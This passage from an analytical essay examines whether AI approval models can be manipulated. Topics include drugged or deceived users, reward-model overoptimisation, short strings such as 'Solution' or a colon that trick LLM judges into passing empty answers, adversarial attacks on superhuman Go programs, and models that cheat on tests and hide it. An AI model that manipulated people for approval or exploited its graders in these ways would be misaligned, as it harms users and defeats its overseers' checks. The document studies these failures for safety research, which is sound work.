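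This is true of conduct that the engineers can see and score, but Bensinger's rejoinder was about what they can't see. He imagined trying to build a machine that wants as much diamond in the universe as possible, and getting one that wants to calculate digits of pi but makes diamonds for now because it believes this will let it calculate more digits. The two machines do the same things in training, so they get the same scores. The example shows that high scores alone can't rule out the pi machine, though it doesn't show that training tends to produce it.

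### Ordinary judgements and idealised ones

Soares accepted that GPT-4 could answer everyday moral questions, such as whether to call an ambulance when Alice is in labour and your car has a flat tyre. But he said the hard part of value specification had always been singling out concepts that remain worth pursuing when something very powerful pursues them. Barnett replied that ordinary people can presumably do this, and that GPT-4 could nearly match them. Soares disagreed. He thinks people can't do it directly, in a form suitable for connecting to a superintelligent optimiser, but that sufficiently careful people could do it indirectly, by pointing to whatever humans would conclude after the right sort of reflection.

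Barnett asked Soares to name something in this area that humans can do but models still couldn't do by, say, 2028. Soares suggested training a model only on text from 1990 or earlier and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. He didn't expect it to come up with the idea of pointing to human values indirectly. He deserves credit for offering a test, but he admitted that it bears only tangentially on the ability in question. It mostly measures whether a model can have an original philosophical idea, and most people who would refuse a dopamine drip would fail it.

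One reader of the exchange thought that the two camps meant different things by "human values". Barnett and most of the commenters meant what you learn by asking people what they value and what they would do in various situations. MIRI's writers often meant something like coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's name for what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought more carefully. GPT-4 can report what people say they value and would do, but working out their extrapolated volition might require moral thinking that nobody has done yet, which this reader considered about as hard as making new scientific discoveries.

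Barnett partly agreed, but pointed out that MIRI had also called the more modest goal hard. Yudkowsky had proposed building machines for limited tasks before anything more ambitious, and the Arbital page on such machines said that starting with them might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". The difficulties it listed as likely to remain included explaining "cure cancer" to a machine in a way that would not lead it to kill the patients. A system that follows ordinary instructions sensibly has made progress on that problem.

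Ordinary judgement is good enough to assess the drips and jars. Nobody has to work out humanity's ideal values to know that the user doesn't want her assistant to sedate her. Idealised values matter more for plans that people have never considered or would judge differently after reflection. A model that has learned from people's existing opinions has less evidence about how to judge those plans.

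### Does a model only predict?

Yudkowsky's distinction between prediction and preference assumes that we can tell whether GPT-4 only predicts human preferences or also has them. The alignment researcher Alex Turner asked what people have learned about the insides of these networks that would make them more likely to say "it only predicts human preferences" if that were true than if it were false.

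The best argument Turner could imagine for the claim that language models are "just predictors" was that engineers first train them by scoring their predictions of text. He thought this much too weak to support a strong claim about what goes on inside them. If models do make decisions, then a developer's success in making one less sycophantic would be real evidence of control over its motivations, and Turner knew of no basis for confidently ruling this out. He thought it quite possible that models have human-like motives, but he did not claim that they do. Another participant answered that "just predictors" is only a reminder that a model outputs probabilities for the next piece of text and that programmers decide what to do with them. On this reading, the phrase is not a claim about why a model gives one output rather than another, and Turner broadly agreed.

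Turner is right that the training method alone can't establish that a model "merely predicts", if that is a claim about mechanism. But his argument also weakens the case for confident optimism, since we can't infer the mechanism from a model's helpful replies either. We can avoid some of this trouble by asking what a system reliably steers towards, and under what conditions. Vojtěch Kovařík, who broadly shared MIRI's reading of the old argument, put his objection in roughly those terms. He wrote that current language models do care about our preferences, and that the question is whether powerful ones will care robustly. That would require them to care about nothing else, to extend their concern correctly to new cases, and to keep it under much heavier optimisation. He said he would become more hopeful if developers could build models that users can't talk into breaking their rules, without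 extra filters on inputs and outputs.

A year after his post, Barnett restated his argument to rely more on what models do than on what they can judge. Around 2015, he wrote, people who worried about AI commonly imagined a system that would follow its assigned goal to the letter, with catastrophic results in edge cases. Language models usually carry out instructions as users intend them. This version of the argument is better because it offers evidence about motivation as well as specification. It is also easier to overextend, since Bostrom's AI with the happy sponsor also behaved well under ordinary conditions.

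### The argument since the 2025 book

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that losing control of superhuman AI is the default outcome of building it, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). They have kept this conclusion since the arrival of language models but changed how they argue for it. In *If AIs are trained on human data*, an answer on the book's website, they consider whether this training makes an AI more likely to care about what humans care about, and reply, "Yes, but this doesn't help much." They compare it to hoping that monkeys at typewriters will produce only the first act of *Hamlet*, with the typos corrected, which is astronomically likelier than the complete works of Shakespeare but still won't happen.

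The comparison illustrates their view but doesn't support it, because monkeys type at random, whereas developers select for the behaviour they want over a very large number of training steps. Their reason for the view is that such selection tends to produce substitutes for the thing selected. When the host of the podcast Clearer Thinking asked Soares why helpful chatbots shouldn't give us hope, he cited the book's analogy with human evolution. Natural selection "trained" humans to pass on their genes, and they ended up caring about loosely related things and inventing birth control. In *Doesn't the Claude chatbot show signs of being aligned?*, another of the online answers, he and Yudkowsky expect Anthropic's chatbot, trained to be harmless, to end up likewise with a brittle stand-in for harmlessness.

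Human evolution shows that selection can produce minds that don't pursue what they were selected for, but one case can't show how often this happens. Our ancestors also had no concept of genes and no way to learn one, so they could not have made spreading their genes a goal. A language model, by contrast, can explain what its developers mean by "harmless". This understanding doesn't make the model adopt harmlessness as a goal, but it removes one obstacle that our ancestors faced.

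The same answer distinguishes what Claude knows, what it says and what it cares about. It compares a language model to an actress who learns to imitate particular drunks in a bar without getting drunk herself. *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?* similarly argues that a network can get very good at predicting an angry person's words without being angry. The authors write, more tentatively, that as of mid-2025 it may not make sense to speak of Claude's preferences at all, and that nobody can read the network well enough to check. They also cite models that cheat on programming tests and then hide it, so a model that knows a rule evidently doesn't always follow it.

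More optimistic researchers draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same chatbots. *Alignment will happen by default*, an essay that appeared online by November 2025, argues that getting AIs to do what people intend "is basically happening". In the classic story, the author writes, optimising for proxies makes an AI value things that humans don't, but the author observes that models keep getting smarter and are still nice and somewhat naive. This is a fair test of the classic story if it predicted trouble at this level of ability, though Yudkowsky and Soares would say that it didn't.

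Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, holds a position between the two. He thinks today's language models are basically fine, chiefly because they learned by imitating people, but he expects AI that doesn't imitate people at all to replace them before superintelligence. If he is right, GPT-4's good sense is real but will be of little use when superintelligence arrives, which is when it is most needed.

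Joe Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* criticises one of the book's central arguments from a more practical starting point. Carlsmith wants developers to control both what AIs are motivated to do and what options they have, well enough to use their labour safely. On that approach, an AI's values might not have to match ours exactly, as long as it behaves well with the options it actually gets. Barnett is also still a critic. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* includes "Unfalsifiable stories of doom", an essay he wrote with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, in its list of critiques.

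Developers now write down much of what they want in ordinary prose. OpenAI uses its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, to instruct the assistant not to steer users towards an agenda of its own, whether by psychological manipulation or by hiding relevant facts. Anthropic uses its January 2026 constitution for Claude to ask the model to change people's minds by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument, and not by exploiting their psychological weaknesses.

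A model that understands "manipulation" can apply the word to cases nobody listed, so these documents, unlike Muehlhauser's cake recipe, don't have to list everything to leave out. This is about as close as anyone has come to Barnett's value function in daily use. But the documents only describe what developers want, and developers still have to train the model to behave that way.

### What each side now grants

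Barnett grants that MIRI expected advanced machines to understand people, that value specification is not completely solved, and that motivation is a separate problem that GPT-4 doesn't solve. He also regrets his wording, which he thinks made him easy to misread.

Yudkowsky admits that he and his colleagues did not expect GPT-4 and says this is partly why their older explanations are so easy to misread now. Bensinger wrote that MIRI should have been more explicit about the importance of inner alignment, roughly the problem of getting the machine to pursue the goal you chose. Soares went further and said that value learning isn't "all that hard" if you are allowed to point to human values indirectly, though you still have to get the pointing right.

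By 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares also granted in *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* that modern AIs are helpful, or at least harmless, to most users most of the time. They don't think this can be extrapolated. They write in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* that acting nice 95 percent of the time doesn't make an AI 95 percent nice.

These concessions remove one version of the drip story, in which the machine drugs people because its programmers couldn't explain what they meant by happiness. Programmers can now explain it in English to a system that understands the explanation fairly well. Barnett's opponents still defend the version in which the system understands the explanation but aims at something else. Soares also still doubts whether an ordinary grasp of human values would be good enough if something very powerful acted on it.

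## Does a learned concept of approval cover a drugged or rewired approver?

If the assistant ranks its plans by a concept of approval that it learned from its user, whether it would still drug her depends on which concept it learned. In everyday life, someone who approves of a letter usually says so, feels pleased with it, and would say the same if nobody had tried to influence her. A drug could make her say she approves of the letter and feel pleased with it, even if she would not have approved without the drug.

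### Three concepts that fit the same ratings

The table shows how three candidate concepts would score the same events. The first two rows describe ordinary events, and the rest involve tampering, which means changing the process that evaluates the system instead of doing the task. That process includes the evaluator's mind.

| What happens | "She says yes" | "She feels satisfied" | "She would say yes if not interfered with" |
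|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant drafts a good letter | High | High | High |
| The assistant drafts a letter that she can see is bad | Low | Low | Low |
| It tells her falsely that the letter got her the job | High | High | Low |
| It drugs her until she is content with anything | High | High | Low |
| It sedates her so heavily that she is blissful but can't speak | Low | High | Low |
| It rewires her to say yes while she feels wretched | High | Low | Low |

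If the training data contain only events like those in the first two rows, all three concepts predict every rating correctly, just as more than one way of sorting fitted Yudkowsky's list of smiles. Philosophers call this underdetermination. Another million ratings of ordinary letters wouldn't distinguish the three concepts, because they all predict the same ratings for those letters.

Engineers can log what the user says and perhaps measure how she feels, but they can never directly record the third concept, what she would have said without interference, because it concerns a situation that didn't happen. In ordinary cases her actual answer is a good substitute. People also disagree about which influences count as interference, though hardly anyone would dispute that the drug and the rewiring do.

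Stuart Armstrong calls the general task concept extrapolation. A 2022 interview with him on the AI safety podcast AXRP (episode 18) describes it as extending a concept sensibly to situations where things are different. One of the interview's examples is what happens to "mass" when a system learns about special relativity. At everyday speeds, physicists can define an object's mass by its momentum at a given speed or by its energy at rest, and get the same number. Near the speed of light the two definitions give different numbers, and no measurement of a slow object could have shown which one "mass" meant.

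### What the assistant has read

An approval model built from a language model has been trained on a great deal of writing about drugged and manipulated people before it is trained on any ratings. *Brave New World* portrays a population kept content by a drug as a nightmare. Doctors are not allowed to treat a sedated patient's nod as consent to surgery, and courts can set aside a contract signed by someone too drunk to understand it. Writers disagree about persuasion and advertising, but very few defend brainwashing people into agreeing with them.

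John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, has a more general argument for expecting machines to share such distinctions. A tank of gas contains trillions of trillions of molecules, but someone across the room needs little more than its temperature and pressure to predict whether it will burst, because the other details hardly affect anything at a distance. Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that the world is full of such summaries, and that many different kinds of learner will find roughly the same ones because they are useful for prediction. Many of these summaries would be concepts that people already have words for.

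Approval without interference looks like a good candidate for a concept an AI would learn. If a user freely says that she likes a letter the assistant drafted, we can predict that she will send it and perhaps recommend the assistant to a friend. If she says so under heavy sedation, we can predict very little about what she will do once the drug wears off. A system that modelled people well would therefore need to distinguish the two, even if nobody had taught it to.

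But saying yes and feeling satisfied are also useful for prediction, so a good model of people should contain all three concepts in the table. Wentworth's argument therefore gives us reason to expect that the right one will be available, but we can't infer from it which of the three the training on ratings will select.

### Would people plug in?

Philosophers have been asking people about a case similar to the drugged user for fifty years. In 1974 Robert Nozick imagined an experience machine that could give you any experiences you wanted, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. You wouldn't know you were in it. He expected most people to refuse, and took this as evidence that we care about more than how our lives feel from the inside.

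Most people say they would refuse to plug into Nozick's experience machine. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, reports that only 16% of the 79 people Dan Weijers asked about Nozick's original version would plug in. Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick’s experience machine*, tested a shorter version, and 71% refused, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*. Among 1,642 philosophers in PhilPapers' 2020 *Survey Results*, about 77% said they would not enter and 13% said they would. A system that had learned to predict people's answers would predict that the average user doesn't want to plug in.

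The answers are less stable than they appear from those figures. Felipe De Brigard reversed the question by asking people to imagine they had been in a machine all along and could now leave. When they were told nothing about their real lives, 54% wanted to go back to reality, as The Chronicle of Higher Education reported. Only 13% did if they were really in a maximum-security prison, and 50% did if they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. De Brigard attributes this to people favouring whatever state they are already in. His samples were small and consisted of philosophy students, so the exact percentages don't deserve much weight.

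The reversal is still awkward for an approval model. On these numbers, about one in six people would say yes if a machine asked before plugging them in, but nearly half would say yes if it plugged them in first and asked afterwards. De Brigard's subjects were only imagining that they had been plugged in, and approval might be higher among people whose brains had been adjusted to make them like it.

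People will also give up some reality for enough pleasure. Weijers asked another 82 people whether a stranger called Boris should choose a life in a machine or a real one. Boris had already spent half his life in the machine and had nearly all his best experiences there, and 54.5% thought he should choose it. Rowland suspected that the extra pleasure explained this, so he gave 81 people a version in which both lives would be equally happy, and 73 of them chose the real life for Boris.

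The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Rowland's study badly flawed because he didn't let people answer that the two lives were equally good. That seems too harsh, because Rowland asked his subjects to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference. His result fits the view that people value real life for its own sake but will give it up for a large enough gain. That view is not very reassuring if the AI weighing the trade can offer enormous pleasure.

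The drug seems to bother people less than the tank. When Hindriks and Douven replaced the machine with a pill, the share who accepted rose from 29% to 53%. According to the encyclopedia, the pill poses a different choice because it changes how you feel without cutting you off from the world. In that respect, Marcus's dopamine drip is more like the pill than like Nozick's tank.

All of these surveys offered people a choice, whereas Bostrom's machine doesn't. Someone who would happily take the pill might be furious to learn she had been given it secretly. So the surveys support only the fairly narrow conclusion that most people refuse a wholly simulated life when asked beforehand. Their answers also depend on who is asked and when, so an approval model needs to represent those things as well as whether bliss is good.

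### What people and models count as consent

The human concept of consent may not exclude deception. In an experiment by the legal scholar Roseanna Sommers, a customer buys something only to earn reward points for a trip, and plans to give the item to charity. In one version the clerk lies about what the item is. In the other the clerk lies about the points, which are all the customer cares about. People rated the lie about the points as mattering more to him (6.31 against 5.46 on a seven-point scale), but they also thought he had consented more in that version (4.72 against 3.68). The 4.72 average is above the middle of the scale, so on balance they thought he had consented despite the lie about the points.

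Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, repeated the experiment on eight language models, including GPT-5 Chat, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek R1. He told each model to play one of 202 invented people and ran every judgement in a fresh session, so that a model couldn't match its answers to earlier ones. Seven of the eight, like people, rated consent higher when the lie was about the points. But the models' ratings were much lower than people's overall, averaging 2.42 for the lie about the points and 2.08 for the lie about the item.

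In this case, the models were stricter than people are about a yes obtained by deception. Arbel speculates that developers' later training lowered the ratings, though his design can't show this. The error is on the safe side for a user worried about her assistant, but it is still an error if the aim was to copy the human concept. Arbel tested only deception and did not ask the models about a customer whom the clerk had drugged or rewired, so his results apply to only one row of the table.

 

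*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes a model that looks for manipulative cues in conversations. Its developers checked it against 5,401 annotations by crowd-workers and others by experts. They then used it only on conversations about public policy, the only topic on which they had validated it.

### Knowing a concept and being trained on it

Even if the model's general knowledge includes the right concept, the ratings may fit the wrong one better. Suppose the user compares 1,000 pairs of drafts, and in 20 of them she picks a flattering draft that she would have rejected if she had noticed it contained a falsehood. The model could learn the concept "what she picks" or the concept "what she would pick if nobody misled her". Under either concept, it gives a 90% probability to the draft that fits the concept.

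The two concepts do equally well on 980 of the pairs. On each of the other 20, "what she picks" gives her actual choice a probability of 90%, and the concept we want gives it 10%. Over all 20, the ratio is 9^20, or about 10^19. If training again favours simplicity by a factor of two per bit, the concept we want would have to be about 63 bits simpler to offset that ratio. It is probably more complicated, because it has to include some notion of being misled.

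Real training doesn't weigh hypotheses this neatly, and engineers often stop it before the model has fitted every quirk of the data. But the calculation shows why better knowledge of people isn't enough. Training rewards the model for predicting this user's choices, including her mistakes, and it can predict those mistakes more accurately if it understands exactly how flattery works on her.

### Coins and smiling faces

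Experiments on goal misgeneralisation had already produced this kind of failure in small systems. In goal misgeneralisation, a system stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal its developers didn't intend. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple platform game, rewarding it for reaching a coin at the far right of each level. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent tended to ignore the coin and run skilfully to the far right. Going right and getting the coin had earned the same reward throughout training. The experiment shows that the failure can happen, but the agent had never read anything about coins, so its behaviour isn't a good guide to how often a language model would make the same mistake.

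Armstrong's company, Aligned AI, turned the problem into a test called HappyFaces, which it describes in *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*. Each image shows a face with a word written across it. In the labelled training images, every smiling face has the word "HAPPY" and every unsmiling face has the word "SAD", so a network could fit the labels by learning to classify the images by expression or by word. Aligned AI expected a typical network to use the words, because they are more prominent.

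Neither answer is wrong in itself, since the engineers might have wanted a text reader. To pass the test, an algorithm must therefore produce both classifiers, so that a person can later say which one was intended. It gets the labelled images and a set of unlabelled ones, some of which show a smile with "SAD" or a straight face with "HAPPY". It passes if each classifier is right on more than 90% of a balanced set of images. Aligned AI's own method scored 92.5% when only 10% of the unlabelled images were mismatched. As that share varied from 0% to 30%, the method averaged 0.903 on a scale where 1 is perfect and mostly random behaviour can score 0.75.

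This is encouraging, because a single question to a person can resolve an ambiguity that thousands of ordinary labels leave open. But the algorithm was set up to find two classifiers, and it had some mismatched images. One commenter on the benchmark suggested that a system prepared for every possible split would need more than two classifiers. Our table has three concepts, and others are easy to invent. An assistant that has only seen ordinary users has no mismatched cases unless it imagines them. Aligned AI hoped eventually to have a method that could work from one hypothetical image. For the assistant, that would mean noticing the ambiguity before it acted on the sedation plan.

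### Deep values and surface preferences

A larger test, *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025), uses language models, which have learned what the words mean. It gives the example of a healthcare assistant whose user keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain her options, and who all happen to be family doctors. The assistant might learn that she values having a say in her treatment, or only that she likes family doctors. If it learns only that she likes family doctors, it would steer her away from a specialist who explains things well.

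The benchmark includes such coincidences by design. In one case, a user always chooses an AI tool that avoids harm and uses formal language over one that promotes justice and uses informal language. After 5, 20 or 40 such choices, the researchers swap the styles, so avoiding harm now comes with informal language. The model then predicts which tool the user would choose. Its score is the share of predictions that follow the value rather than the style, so random guessing would score 0.50.

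Nine models from Google, OpenAI and Meta averaged 0.30 over 104,725 answers. Every model scored below chance, from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 mini to 0.40 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Giving them more examples made almost no difference, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the average to 0.25, apparently because their reasoning kept mentioning the surface features. Explicitly telling them to choose by the deeper value raised the average only to 0.33.

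When Ashkinaze and colleagues told the models which values the options expressed, the models matched options to values accurately, but they had trouble inferring a value from a pattern of choices. This is quite close to the worry about approval, that a model can define interference correctly and still treat a user's ratings as only a record of when she said yes.

There are good reasons not to read too much into 0.30. A user who has picked the formal tool forty times may simply like formality, and *Deep Value Benchmark* acknowledges that following the value isn't always the reasonable prediction. It reports that people given similar material predicted the value-based choice 91% of the time, but the researchers had told them which value the user held, so this isn't a human score on the same task. The value and the surface feature also coincided in every example, which is rare in life. The models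 learned from examples in a prompt, without any change to their weights, so the result is only indirect evidence about training on ratings. The newest model tested dates from April 2025, and later models may do better.

The values in the benchmark were also unrelated to tampering. Models may find it easier to recognize that drugging someone invalidates her approval than to guess whether a stranger cares more about justice or formality, because people have written much more about drugging. The benchmark gives a reason to test whether models recognize this, but 0.30 is not an estimate of how often an assistant would approve of sedation.

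### Adding the missing rows

The obvious remedy is to add the missing rows of the table to the training data. Engineers can write descriptions of drugged, deceived and rewired users and have sober people label them as bad outcomes. In the example of the 1,000 drafts, 40 such cases would outweigh the 20 flattering ones and change the ratio from 10^19 against the right concept to 10^19 in its favour.

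Something similar works for simpler preferences. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) examines preference training in which irrelevant features happen to predict the winning option. On a test where those features carried no information, the model was right 71.0% of the time. Adding pairs marked as ties to the training data raised this to 81.1%. A tie between two options that differ in some feature is evidence that the feature shouldn't count for much.

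The repair lowered accuracy from 86.0% to 84.2% on data resembling the original training set, because the irrelevant features helped there. A developer who tested only on ordinary cases would have concluded that the repaired model was worse. An approval model that stopped counting a flattered user's yes as approval could look worse in the same way, since it would predict her ordinary clicks less accurately.

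Adding examples doesn't fully solve the problem either. If every added example involves a drug or a lie, the model might learn "she says yes, and there are no drugs or lies", which fits the new data but still gives a rewired user's yes the highest score. A language model is less likely to make that mistake than a network trained on nothing about people, because it already has a general concept of interference that covers all the examples. But engineers would still have to test it on kinds of tampering they had left out of the training data, and a planner searching for high scores might find a kind they hadn't thought of.

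## Does searching for highly approved plans turn up plans that deceive the judge?

A planner that chooses the highest-scoring of many plans is unusually likely to pick one that its approval model has overrated. Engineers usually test the model on plans that weren't selected for their scores, so it can do well on the test and still be unreliable for choosing plans.

### One plan in a million

Suppose the assistant generates random plans for helping its user. One plan in a million is manipulative, and the approval model scores it above every honest plan. The model scores all the others correctly, so it is 99.9999% accurate. Engineers who tested it on 10,000 random plans would have about a 1% chance of seeing the mistake.

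If the assistant considers n plans, the chance that at least one is manipulative is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^n. A manipulative plan always wins, so this is also the chance that the assistant chooses one.

| Plans considered | Chance that the top plan is manipulative |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 99.995% |

The approval model is the same in every row. The figures are invented, and they depend heavily on the assumption that the model scores the manipulative plan above every honest one. If the model overrated that plan only slightly, a large search would usually find an honest plan with a higher score, and searching more would make the assistant safer. The danger of searching more depends on whether the model gives its very highest scores to any plans it overrates, and ordinary accuracy tests reveal very little about that.

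Real planners don't draw plans at random, so their chance of finding a manipulative plan also depends on how they search. A planner that learns from the scores which plans do well may find one after a few thousand tries, if similar plans also score well. A planner that starts from sensible plans and changes them only a little may never get near one.

An adversarial input is one that turns up in a search for high scores and that a learned judge scores wrongly. It counts as adversarial even if nobody is trying to fool the judge.

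### When more search starts to hurt

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in language models. They called it overoptimization, which means optimizing for a proxy so strongly that its score rises while the quantity people want falls.

Human ratings are expensive, so "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the gold model, in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The paper trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. It then optimised a language model's answers against a proxy and tracked how the gold model scored them.

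They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. The other way was reinforcement learning, which works like the assistant's training on reward-model scores. To compare amounts of optimisation, they used the KL divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. For best-of-n it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n, which comes to about 6 for 1,000 answers and 10 for 60,000. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, and R for the gain in gold score over the original model, they found:

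- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

In both formulas, α stands for the early benefit of optimising and β for how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that benefit. With the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-n gives its largest gain at d = 2, which takes about 150 answers, and has lost all of it by d = 4, which takes about 24 million. The shape of the curve is based on experimental results. Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then used it to predict what would happen with 60,000. This makes it a good deal more convincing than a curve fitted to data already collected.

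Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they could withstand more optimisation, and more training data also helped. A penalty for moving away from the original model did no better than stopping early. Making the language model itself larger did not worsen overoptimisation, although the experiments compared only two sizes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, from 2024, reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train no separate reward model.

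If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, searching more would partly select for lucky noise, but the expected gold score would keep rising. If noise made up half the variance, an answer that the proxy put 4 points above average would really be about 2 points above average. Gao and colleagues therefore blame the fall in the gold score mostly on a different kind of error. For instance, a proxy may learn from ordinary examples that longer answers are better, and keep rewarding length even when answers become absurdly long.

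The gradual decline in these results gives engineers a chance to notice it and stop, but it would be rash to assume the same of the manipulative plan. A search over 60,000 random plans would choose that plan only about 6% of the time, and the average score could still look healthy. In a search over a million plans, it would be the most likely choice. Gao and colleagues did not expect their models to be capable of actively manipulating a proxy, and they warn that the formulas may break down for models that are.

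### Judges that pass an empty answer

Developers now often use a language model to judge answers. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run that collapsed. A model was being trained to answer questions, and the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, compared each response with the correct answer and marked it right or wrong. The model stopped solving the questions and wrote only "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge kept marking as correct.

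They then tried ten such strings on a range of judges, using five sets of questions. Some were openings like these, and others were just a colon, a full stop or a blank space. The table shows the results alongside each judge's accuracy on VerifyBench, a public test of how well judges mark more ordinary answers. The worst case is the highest rate for any one string on any one set of questions.

| Judge | Accuracy on ordinary answers | Empty answers passed, average | Empty answers passed, worst case |
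|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 94% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 96% | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Master-RM-7B | 94% | 0.1% | 2.9% |

The accuracy column would give nobody a reason to avoid Qwen2.5-72B. It is also the judge that the training run broke.

*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of such attacks, attributes the failure to judges solving the question themselves instead of assessing the answer they are given, a tendency that gets stronger in larger models. One experiment by Zhao and colleagues fits this explanation. When they hid the question and showed Qwen2.5-72B only the response and the correct answer, its false passes on school mathematics fell from 87.6% to zero. On more general reasoning questions they fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so the explanation is probably incomplete. Asking the judge to reason step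 by step and take a vote helped a lot on one set of questions but made results worse on another.

Master-RM-7B, in the last row, is their repaired judge. They took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these fragments as incorrect and added them to the training data. The fragments included none of the ten test strings. The repair also worked against colons and blank spaces, and the judge's agreement with human markers still matched GPT-4o's.

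So a repair that takes little effort can work well beyond its own examples, but it may not work against somebody who searches for new failures. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) automated the search for short strings that fool judges and got false passes more than 90% of the time in 22 of 24 pairings of a judge with a set of questions.

The judges in the table are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well reject a bare colon. But their task was easy because they were given the correct answer, and an approval model has no correct answer to check against when it assesses a plan for someone's life. The collapsed run is also a useful example because it involved no visible scheming. Empty answers scored well, so training made them more common.

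### Superhuman players with a blind spot

Perhaps judges fail like this because they aren't good enough yet. We can check this in the board game Go, where the best programs have been far better than any human for years. KataGo, a leading open-source program, searches ahead through possible moves and uses a neural network to evaluate the resulting positions.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an adversary program that learned to beat the Go program KataGo by playing against a frozen copy of it. The adversary loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo by luring it into forming a ring of stones, which KataGo wrongly treats as safe until the adversary captures it. The attack works even when KataGo takes ten million search steps per move, and one of the researchers, a Go expert, learned to carry it out without a program's help.

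In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. The original attack had won 97% of its games against an undefended KataGo.

KataGo's developer had tried the first defence, adding examples of the ring attack to its training. The defended program never lost to the original adversary. But after further training, with 8% of the computing power used for the defence, the adversary's win rate rose back to 92%. Another adversary won 91% of its games with a new trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones.

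The second defence was a nine-round arms race in which an adversary learned to attack and KataGo learned to resist. The final KataGo beat nearly every adversary it had trained against. But a new adversary, trained with less than 5% of KataGo's computing power, beat it in 81% of games when KataGo took 512 search steps per move. At 4,096 steps, the new adversary won only 4% of games, but the last adversary from the arms race still won 42% at 65,536 steps.

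The third defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the old type. The new network lost 78% of its games to a retrained adversary.

A robust Go program may still be possible. The defences increased the compute needed to find a successful attack, and Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually be enough. They found that defending against any fixed attack takes little compute. But each new adversary found a variation, usually another kind of ring, that beat KataGo even though KataGo is superhuman on average and a human player could easily learn to handle the attack.

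An assistant that searches against its own approval model has some of the adversary's advantages, since it can consult the model as often as it likes. But the adversary was built to make KataGo lose, and whether an assistant also works against its approval model depends on what the assistant is trying to achieve.

### Wanting a good grade and wanting a good result

Alex Turner built an argument around this in 2022, partly with Garrett Baker. They describe a mother who wants her son to work hard and behave well at school. She could make him care about working hard and behaving well, or about doing whatever she would evaluate as working hard and behaving well. At first the two versions of the son act alike. As the second gets cleverer, he studies how his mother evaluates things. He notices that she has a crush on the gym teacher and rates plans a little higher when they involve the teacher,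 so he spends less time working and more time near the gym. Eventually he finds a bizarre action that makes his model of her return a score of ten million.

The first boy has no reason to look for such an action, because it wouldn't involve any hard work. Turner calls a system like the second boy a grader-optimizer. Its only aim is to get a high output from the grader, so it has an incentive to find the grader's mistakes.

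His argument applies even when there is no physical grader to tamper with, as when the grade is a mathematical function or the answer to "how highly would Einstein rate this plan?" He doesn't object to developers using grades in training, so long as the trained system doesn't end up caring about the grades themselves. He thinks the problem is no easier for simple goals such as planting flowers, which suggests to him that the complexity of human values isn't the main obstacle. He gave about a 95% chance that nobody will train a grader that is secure against a planner of similar intelligence, and about 90% even if the grader is reasonably smarter. He expects the problem to be mild for approval-directed agents, which choose one action at a time by predicted approval, but only if they have few actions to choose from.

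Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, agreed that this was an important argument about grader-optimizers, but asked what the alternative was. Somebody has to instil the first boy's values, and that can go slightly wrong too. The mother might accidentally raise a boy who values challenges and enrols in harder and harder courses while his grades collapse. Similarly, developers who want an AI to value diamonds might mistakenly reward it when it holds up a picture of one, and the AI would then use all its intelligence to pursue pictures.

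Shah also thought Turner was demanding too much of graders. A grader only has to be good enough that the particular planner it judges can't exploit it. It could read the plan and all the reasoning behind it, and it could reject any proposal to make the planner smarter without improving the grader to match.

Byrnes similarly objected that Turner's case was really against simple, unchanging graders that face an enormous range of strange plans. If a programmer wants diamonds, the AI may act on its own understanding of diamonds or on a grader's. Either can differ from the programmer's, and when it does, the programmer will see the AI exploiting an edge case. The conflict looks milder in the first design only because the description leaves out the programmer.

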